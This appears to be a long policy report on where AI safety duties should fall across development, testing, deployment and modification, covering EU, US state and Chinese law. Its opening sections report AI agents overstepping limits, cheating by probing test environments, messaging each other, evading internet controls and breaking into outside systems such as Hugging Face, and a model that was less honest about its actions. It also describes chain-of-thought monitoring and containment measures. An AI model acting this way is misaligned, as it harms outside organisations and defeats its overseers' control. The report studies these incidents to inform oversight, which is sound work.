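The causes began in training. An agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI later found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Training had then reinforced these attempts, which may explain part of what happened in July.

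OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The tests also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews used in OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

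Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access. When the affected system had an outage on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know how much the team's observations mattered, so engineers rebuilt the system and restarted the tests.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, a period that excludes the training runs where the behaviour began. METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run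 the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

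Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

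Anthropic names two checks that would have helped: a careful search for routes to the internet before the tests, and live monitoring of the logs. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would probably not have been enough. The six runs were among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after identifying the systems as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning and then dismissed it. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that were not an experiment. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had an open path to the internet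 and OpenAI's agents did not.

### Harm during training and internal use

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The effect on the chatbot's operator, the outsider affected, was small compared with July, but the failure of the controls was more serious. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were unsure whether to stop it. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of those, they took at least five times as long as allowed.

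The training run already penalised this kind of behaviour correctly, and the agent did it anyway. Training a model not to do something therefore doesn't remove the need for a barrier during that training.

Employees also use models before the public can, and they often give them access to real code and accounts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how some OpenAI staff tried a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, started monitoring whole tasks instead of single steps, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI says that improving the model on the new tests also made its behaviour safer in real use.

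Internal use can serve as a trial before release, with fewer users and closer supervision, but it can still cause harm. An employee who gives an AI agent a long task may not be watching when it acts, and an unwanted message or a deleted file would affect other people just as it would after release.

### Why the usual upstream measures are not enough

An agent with tools can affect people outside its developer's organization before the model is released. Harm can therefore occur during training and testing, which can also introduce the causes of later harm. Most upstream measures address only those causes. Better training tasks might have made OpenAI's research model less likely to cheat in July, but they could not have stopped the agents once the break-in had begun.

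The measures that could have stopped these harms resemble the downstream ones that operators apply to a public service, such as monitoring, limits on tools and the power to switch a model off. Developers need these measures during training, testing and internal use too. Campos and colleagues advise planning safeguards before training, and those plans should include safeguards for the training itself.

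Tests of dangerous abilities are a difficult case because testers deliberately remove a product's safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says this is safe only if the test environment contains the model properly. Monitoring interferes less with such a test, because a program can read the transcripts and limit the model only by stopping a run in an emergency. Clear instructions about which systems are off limits might also have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Cutting every connection to the outside world is safer but makes a test less realistic, and Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to balance safety and realism.

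Developers can't respond to pre-release harm by testing less. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because tests showed that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

### Pauses and new controls

After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also admitted its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting them. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

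OpenAI's September pause was wider. The company stopped training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system again to look for others. It also abandoned training of the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed further incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. In one incident, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

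A pause prevents harm only while it lasts, so its value depends on what the developer changes in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists the changes. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors all internal use that involves tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release to customers.

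According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now stops work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and its research systems halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order, so the automatic stop matters more than the 35-second limit, provided it works this time.

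David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that new rules are enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he resigned and, in an essay published on 3 October, blamed a culture that rushes from one launch to the next. He wants AI companies to adopt overlapping protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. The missed warnings support his view, since a team had seen the agents' messages in May and could have passed that information on without a new safeguard.

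Outsiders can check few of these controls. On 29 September, six US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord promising to monitor models during training as well as deployment and to have an external party assess their practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* stresses that the commitments are voluntary and go little beyond what leading developers had already promised.

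Anthropic postponed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is usually meant to justify deploying a system, as in the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

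In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls a goal it is still working towards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main elements:

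- **Alignment:** developers check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. They also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions.
- **Containment:** developers repeatedly attack their own test environments and every service a model could reach.
- **Monitoring:** alerts go to a person on call and automatically pause a dangerous run, and developers store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

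The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi notes that the guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He wants companies to count an attempted escape as an incident even when a barrier stops it, which would help them notice a problem such as the one in May before anyone outside gets hurt.

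The run that went wrong on 20 September already had a safety case, in which OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but because the safety case stated it, it was clear which part of the argument had failed. Any other run that relied on the same network controls had the same weakness, which was a good reason to pause more than one run.

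*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a version of safety-case-based pacing in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover objects that this may stop development too late, and that dangers such as the theft of a company's research do not depend on deployment. He also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak arguments. Requiring a safety case before training partly answers the timing objection, but it makes a convincing case even harder to produce, because the developer has to argue about a model that does not yet exist in its final form.

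By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases in its own work. On 1 December, InfoCom reported that the company wanted all developers to agree on capability limits and to prove their safeguards were sufficient before crossing one. To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore give poor warning of a problem like July's, which developed during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits.

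### How many AI systems this concerns

All the confirmed cases come from two companies that build some of the world's most capable models and run them as agents, often on hacking tasks. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two announcements in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern, though they show that the risk is real.

For most AI systems, harm still begins with use. When a hospital group tests a letter-summarising assistant on stored letters, the assistant cannot affect anyone outside the test. Wrong summaries harm patients only when doctors rely on them. The nudifier apps likewise harmed people because customers used them, and containment during training would not have prevented this.

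The size of the developer matters less than what the system can reach. If a small company tests an email agent on a live account, the agent could send messages to real customers without having to get past any barrier. A test account that delivers no mail would prevent this at little cost.

There may also be cases that no one has found. Anthropic discovered its own only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. OpenAI also expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Anyone who downloads such a model and tests it as an agent will need containment and monitoring, but often won't have a security team to provide them.

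## Should duties fall on the model's developer or on those who build on it?

A laboratory testing a model it trained and a small company testing a downloaded copy as an agent are at the same stage of work, and either can harm outsiders. Knowing that a measure belongs at the testing stage therefore doesn't settle who has to take it. The same is true of fine-tuning, which a developer may do before release and a hospital group may do a year later.

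One company can also do several of these jobs. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs a store for applications that other people build with them. Lawmakers deciding who should bear a duty therefore have to ask who knows enough to prevent the harm, who can do so cheaply, and how many companies a regulator could supervise.

### Knowledge, cost and numbers

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, collected public comments on who should be accountable for AI systems. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) gives arguments for placing duties on developers and for placing them on deployers. Developers make the critical early decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does. Deployers choose the setting, which largely determines how the system affects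 people, and some risks appear only in that setting. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to concentrate on the companies that operate AI systems, arguing that they make the most important decisions about how the systems affect society.

A hospital group that uses a model to summarise patients' letters knows whether its doctors check the summaries, which a developer cannot learn from testing. But the organisation that uses a system often knows less about its dangers than a regulator might assume. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect trade secrets. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' components work together, so it appears only when someone uses the finished system.

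Cost also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economics of accident law the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. In an invented example, a model often misreads drug doses, and either the developer could correct this for €1 million or each hospital group could add its own check for €20,000. If 200 groups use the model, their checks would cost €4 million, so the developer should act, but if only 10 use it, the checks would cost €200,000, so the groups should act. The two costs are equal at 50 groups.

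The second part of the principle covers harms that several companies could reduce. If the law leaves one of them free of liability, that company will probably do too little to reduce the harm. In the book's example, a badly designed memory component causes an error and a human supervisor approves the result. The supervisor may be liable while the component's designer is not.

One argument for placing duties on developers is that there are far fewer of them to supervise. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the amount of computing power that the EU uses to recognise a general-purpose model, and another 126 that might be. These models came from a much smaller number of companies. By late 2023, over 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify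 models.

These considerations often conflict. For knowledge about chemical weapons, they mostly favour placing the duty on the developer, which can remove the knowledge once for everybody. Preventing a model from leaving an allergy out of a patient summary requires both the developer's knowledge of the model and the hospital's knowledge of the patient.

### When everyone can blame someone else

Dividing the work can weaken everyone's sense of responsibility for the result. In a 2023 interview study, Widder and Nafus found that engineers worked on AI as a chain of separate modules. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), this lets people accept responsibility only for the parts they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere. Also in 2023, Cobbe and colleagues used the term "algorithmic supply chain" for the many actors who together produce and run AI systems, and stressed that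 responsibility depends on political and economic conditions as well as technical choices.

Suppose the hospital group's assistant leaves out an allergy. The hospital blames the software company that sold it the assistant, the software company blames an update to the underlying model, and the model's developer says its terms did not allow medical use without human checks. All three claims may be true. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, and adds that poor records along the chain make it hard to find where the failure occurred or who could repair it.

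The same thing can happen inside one organisation. *No One to Blame* (2026) concludes that when teams and levels of management share responsibility, it can become so diluted that nobody has to answer for a bad outcome. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in may be an example.

Many commenters proposed to the NTIA that accountability should "run with the AI system" through its whole life, with each actor responsible according to its role. The NTIA agreed that both upstream developers and downstream deployers should be accountable. It also wanted developers to tell deployers which uses they intended, and deployers to report back on their modifications and the outcomes, so that developers could adjust the system.

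This would help with the missing knowledge, but the hospital, the software company and the developer could still blame one another, because they disagree about their roles. The NTIA left the division of responsibility to later work, while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes one. The organisation using the system would remain primarily responsible, and suppliers would also answer for a risk in proportion to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the hospital's case, the developer's share would depend on whether it had announced the update and tested its effect on medical text.

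### Rules for companies that modify models

The most detailed comparison of the options is *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They focus on the EU and the UK, assume that lawmakers will regulate upstream developers, and examine what else to do about downstream developers, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's foundation model. They don't cover organisations that use a model unchanged.

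Downstream developers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, whether deliberately or by accident. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service until it followed harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks on the training data did not stop them. Downstream developers can also make a model more capable, for example by teaching it to use a search engine or having it produce several answers and pick the best.

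Williams and colleagues cite a study that measured such improvements by how much extra training computation would produce the same gain. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Few verifiable cases of harm from modified models have been found. Proving that a modification caused a harm is difficult, and journalists usually report misuse without asking whether anyone had altered the model. The argument for new rules therefore rests mainly on experiments showing what modifications can do.

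| Option | Possible measures | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream developers | Register with a regulator; update the documentation; test the modified model; restore weakened safeguards; report incidents | Far more companies to supervise; a heavy burden on start-ups; companies may lack the access or information to find the danger |
| Duties on upstream developers to limit risks from modification | Test how modifications could raise risk; vet customers; monitor or restrict fine-tuning; leave a safety margin | The regulator can't act directly against a harmful modification; developers may forbid too much or watch customers too closely; many measures don't work on open models |
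| No new duties | Publish voluntary guidance; clarify how existing liability law applies | Companies may ignore guidance; victims have little information with which to prove carelessness; courts develop the law slowly |

Regulating only upstream developers would also leave a loophole. A developer legally barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. Rules for downstream developers would close the loophole but could require work that small companies can't do well. Williams and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to comply. The upstream developer would write a safety case with some margin for later changes, and the downstream developer would only have to show that its modified model stays within that margin.

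Liability law has an advantage over both kinds of rule because it can cover dangers that no lawmaker foresaw and applies only when harm has occurred. But a developer's terms of service can shift the cost of a claim to the customer.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance for both groups now. When lawmakers regulate upstream developers, they should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile investigate whether modified models are causing harm, and prepare duties for a small group of downstream developers. Three questions would decide who belongs to that group:

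1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the company that modifies it has no new duties.
2. Has the company knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing power.

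A company in the group would have to register and then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has the risk under control.

The word "knowingly" protects honest companies but leaves some risk uncovered. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a model on harmless letters and weakens its safeguards without noticing. The second question would not cover the group, and the third would do so only if someone had warned the group. A criminal who strips out the safeguards would be covered but would never register, so the rule would mainly give the authorities an offence to prosecute.

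### How a rule for one company changes what the other does

A duty on one company can also reduce the effort of another. In the example from Laufer and colleagues' game given earlier, a minimum standard for the specialist alone lowered final safety from 2 to 1.6. The full game explains why. It has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose developer, the specialist, both or neither.
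2. The two companies agree how to divide the future revenue.
3. The developer decides how much to invest in the model, or withdraws.
4. The specialist decides how much to add for its own application, or withdraws. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

In the complete version, both companies choose a level of performance and a level of safety, each of which brings in revenue and costs money.

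Without a rule, the specialist, which acts last, adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. In the example, it adds 1 unit, whatever the developer has delivered. Each unit from the developer therefore raises the safety of the final product, and the developer's share of the extra revenue makes it worthwhile to invest.

If the specialist has to reach a minimum safety level that it would otherwise miss, it will stop exactly at that minimum. Any extra safety work by the developer then lets the specialist do less, and the final product is no safer. Because the developer's work only saves the specialist money, the developer stops investing.

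If the developer invests as before, it earns 3. If it invests nothing and lets the specialist meet the minimum, its half of the revenue is 2 per unit of safety, so investing nothing is more profitable whenever the minimum is above 1.5. The table applies the game's formulas to the same example, with revenue always split equally.

| Minimum for the specialist | Developer delivers | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
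|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |

Only standards between 1.5 and 2 are harmful. Lower standards change nothing. Higher ones raise safety, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit.

The harmful range is wider when the developer has more bargaining power. It runs from 1.75 to 2 if the developer gets a quarter of the revenue, and from about 1.26 to 2 if it gets three quarters. The companies can also renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.5, but the developer's share rises from half to about 88%, which leaves the specialist, the smaller company, with no profit.

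As the earlier example showed, a minimum for both companies avoids this. They could not simply agree to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. A law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful standard exists whenever both companies get some of the revenue and costs rise with the square of the investment. The proof covers only the game about safety. For the version that also includes performance, they solved 49,686 games by computer and found the same effect. When they regulated only the specialist and varied how the costs of safety and performance interact, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

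The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold in real markets. The developer has to know the rule before it invests, the specialist has to obey it, and safety work by one company has to be able to replace the other's. The two companies must fix their shares of the revenue before either does any work.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a different market, in which one provider sells a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. In this model, a standard that applies only to the companies never reduces the provider's investment in safety.

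Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to how it models competition and bargaining. The order of moves seems especially important. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If its safety training saves an agency money, the agency can afford a higher fee, so the provider still gets paid for the work. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist keeps those savings.

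A rule that applies only to downstream companies is therefore most likely to backfire where a contract fixes the developer's share in advance, and less likely to do so where prices can rise as the model becomes safer.

In Tsoy's analysis, the provider may still invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the value it creates. The agencies would gain as a group by paying for a safer model, but each negotiates alone. A minimum safety standard for the provider would raise its investment. The agencies might then do less themselves, but total safety would not fall. If the standard were too strict, the provider might leave the market.

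Tsoy's model is also purely theoretical and assumes that companies obey the rules. It leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies better to harms like bad advice from a travel chatbot than to an AI helping someone make a biological weapon.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on the provider of a general-purpose model and others on the provider of an AI system built with it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if one company develops a model and another builds it into a product for the EU market, the developer has the duties for the model and the other company has those for the system. This division changes if the developer has expressly excluded the EU market.

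Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date, have a copyright policy and give companies that build on their models information about them that those companies would otherwise lack. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models, must also evaluate those models and protect them against attack.

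Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, can shift responsibility for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to companies downstream. A company becomes the legal provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, modifies it substantially, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool out of a general chatbot takes on the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

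For ordinary general-purpose models, the Act thus requires documents from upstream developers and more demanding safety work from the downstream companies that build high-risk systems. This resembles the one-sided standard in Laufer and colleagues' game. But the developer would have a reason to neglect safety only if its customers did not pay more for a safer model.

Article 25 does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on this in July. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

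The final limit is much more lenient than the Commission's first proposal. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives the draft limit as about 3 × 10²¹ operations (single calculations) for any model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the final limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 1,000 times as high. If the company can't find out or estimate how many operations were used to train the original model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

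A company that passes the limit usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if it has modified a model with systemic risk, it takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Any further training by the original developer, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That would make it harder for the developer to avoid duties by handing the fine-tuning to a subsidiary.

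The limit exempts almost everyone who adapts a model from a provider's duties. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This fits Williams and colleagues' advice to keep any downstream rules narrow at first. The limit is also easier to apply than a judgement about risk.

But the limit measures how much computing power someone used to change a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. If fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, it would have to use more than 30 times as much to reach the limit. Someone could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below the limit. The Commission could still judge such a change significant, since computing power is only an indication, but few companies would expect it to.

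The second question from Williams and colleagues, whether a company knowingly altered the safeguards, would cover this case regardless of what the alteration cost. The EU's later ban on nudifiers takes a similar approach to people who deliberately alter open models.

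## At which stages do current laws act?

The EU's one-third limit for modified models is one way to set when a company's duties begin. Other laws use a different event, such as the first day of a training run, the sale of a product or an accident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the largest count of which stages governments write about.

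### A count of a thousand documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* draws on AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the April edition covers more than 1,000 documents. The researchers classified them with a language model, choosing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

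In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the model scored each document from 1 to 3 on how well it covered each of 24 kinds of risk. A document scores 1 if it never mentions the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences without a specific measure, and 3 if it describes measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The model also labeled which of six OECD lifecycle stages each document covered, from planning and design to operation and monitoring.

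The documents mention risks most often for the deployment stage and the operation and monitoring stage, and less often for data collection and processing. Some risks, such as security weaknesses and loss of privacy, come up at all six stages, while harms to society and dangers specific to the most capable models tend to come up at only a few. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that governments favour downstream controls over early intervention, and recommends more attention to risk during data collection.

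The choice of documents may explain part of this result. Most are English-language texts from the US federal government. Of the documents that the model classified as binding law, 43% are enacted, 46% are defunct and the rest are proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Defunct bills therefore count as much as laws in force. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of which came from annual defence acts. A defence department that buys AI systems mainly has to decide how to use them, so the downstream emphasis may partly reflect military purchasing.

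The classifier also tends to overstate coverage in documents that use the language of governance. In the pilot, "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the model misapplied the category and that nobody should rely on this finding. The researchers are still validating the classifications and advise readers to treat the scores as indications of broad patterns.

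Even a perfect classifier would count mentions, whether or not they impose a duty. Hung and colleagues examined 684 federal documents and found that, for nearly every kind of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. They warn that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* is stricter, scoring 21 prominent laws, standards and company policies only on what they mandate.

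A duty can concern one stage and take effect at another. For example, a law might require a developer to publish a description of its training data on the day it releases a model. A classifier that labels laws by lifecycle stage would correctly label this one with data collection, but the developer would not have to publish anything until release. The stage at which a law acts therefore depends on the event that triggers each duty.

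### What triggers a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies at several stages. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (DLA Piper, 2025), so a company can come under the law on the first day of a training run. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models. A separate transparency report is due when the developer releases a model.

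The table compares SB 53 with seven other sets of rules.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What brings a company under them | What reaches training or internal use | What begins at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Putting a model on the EU market | Notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, if necessary before training ends | Documentation and a summary of the training data; with systemic risk, also testing and incident reports |
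| EU code of practice for these models | Voluntary way to show compliance | Signing it | Safety framework; tests at set points in development | Full safety report |
| EU, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Putting a high-risk system on the market or into use | Standards for data and risk management, which the provider must meet before sale | Human oversight, logging, monitoring |
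| California, SB 53 | In force | Starting to train a model above 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework; assessments of risk from internal use | Transparency report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, with a link to New York | Disclosure statement; safety framework; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Transparency report |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developing frontier models | Safety framework, with independent audits | Transparency duties similar to California's |
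| China, generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Offering a service to the public in China | Rules on training data, once the company offers a service | Controls on content; security assessment of influential services |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Signing it | Monitoring during training | Monitoring during deployment; outside assessment |

New York's law applies earliest in the lifecycle because it covers development. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer has to renew the statement every two years and when the model changes owner. The rule resembles a licence to train, except that the developer only has to file information and pay its share of the costs, not show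 that the model is safe.

New York's method of counting computing power can also bring a model under the law partway through development. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. For example, a company might use 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, expecting to stay below the limit, and then decide to add 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would apply.

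Duties to report incidents can also apply before release. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York will require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for its usual reports.

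These deadlines make companies report incidents faster, but they don't make companies look for them. When Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems, the earliest cases were about three months old. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have revealed them sooner. The laws also focus on very large harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

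The EU's rules depend more on whether a model is on the market, and the AI Act generally exempts research and development before that point. The main exception concerns systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or of learning that it will, which may happen before training ends. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to test such models during development. But rules that depend on the market work poorly for a model that a company never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the July break-in. California and New York impose duties on internal use whether or not a company releases the model.

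China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. But a company that does offer such a service must have used lawful sources for its training data. A company that ignored this requirement until release might have to retrain its model, so a duty that takes effect only at release can influence the earliest stage of development.

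The White House accord covers training directly but is voluntary. The EU package that banned nudifiers also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which contain the Act's most detailed standards for data. In December 2026, the legal duties that apply before release therefore mostly require developers to plan, assess and notify.

### Regulating development or regulating use

California's legislature tried in 2024 to regulate development more strictly. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

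His objection is reasonable for many everyday harms. Suppose a hospital group summarises patients' letters with a small, cheap model, while a shop uses one of the world's largest models to answer questions about delivery times. A law based on model size would cover the shop's supplier but not the hospital's, although a mistake by the hospital's system could kill someone. A law on use could set standards for medical summaries, whatever model produces them. It would also leave researchers free to train models that never affect a patient.

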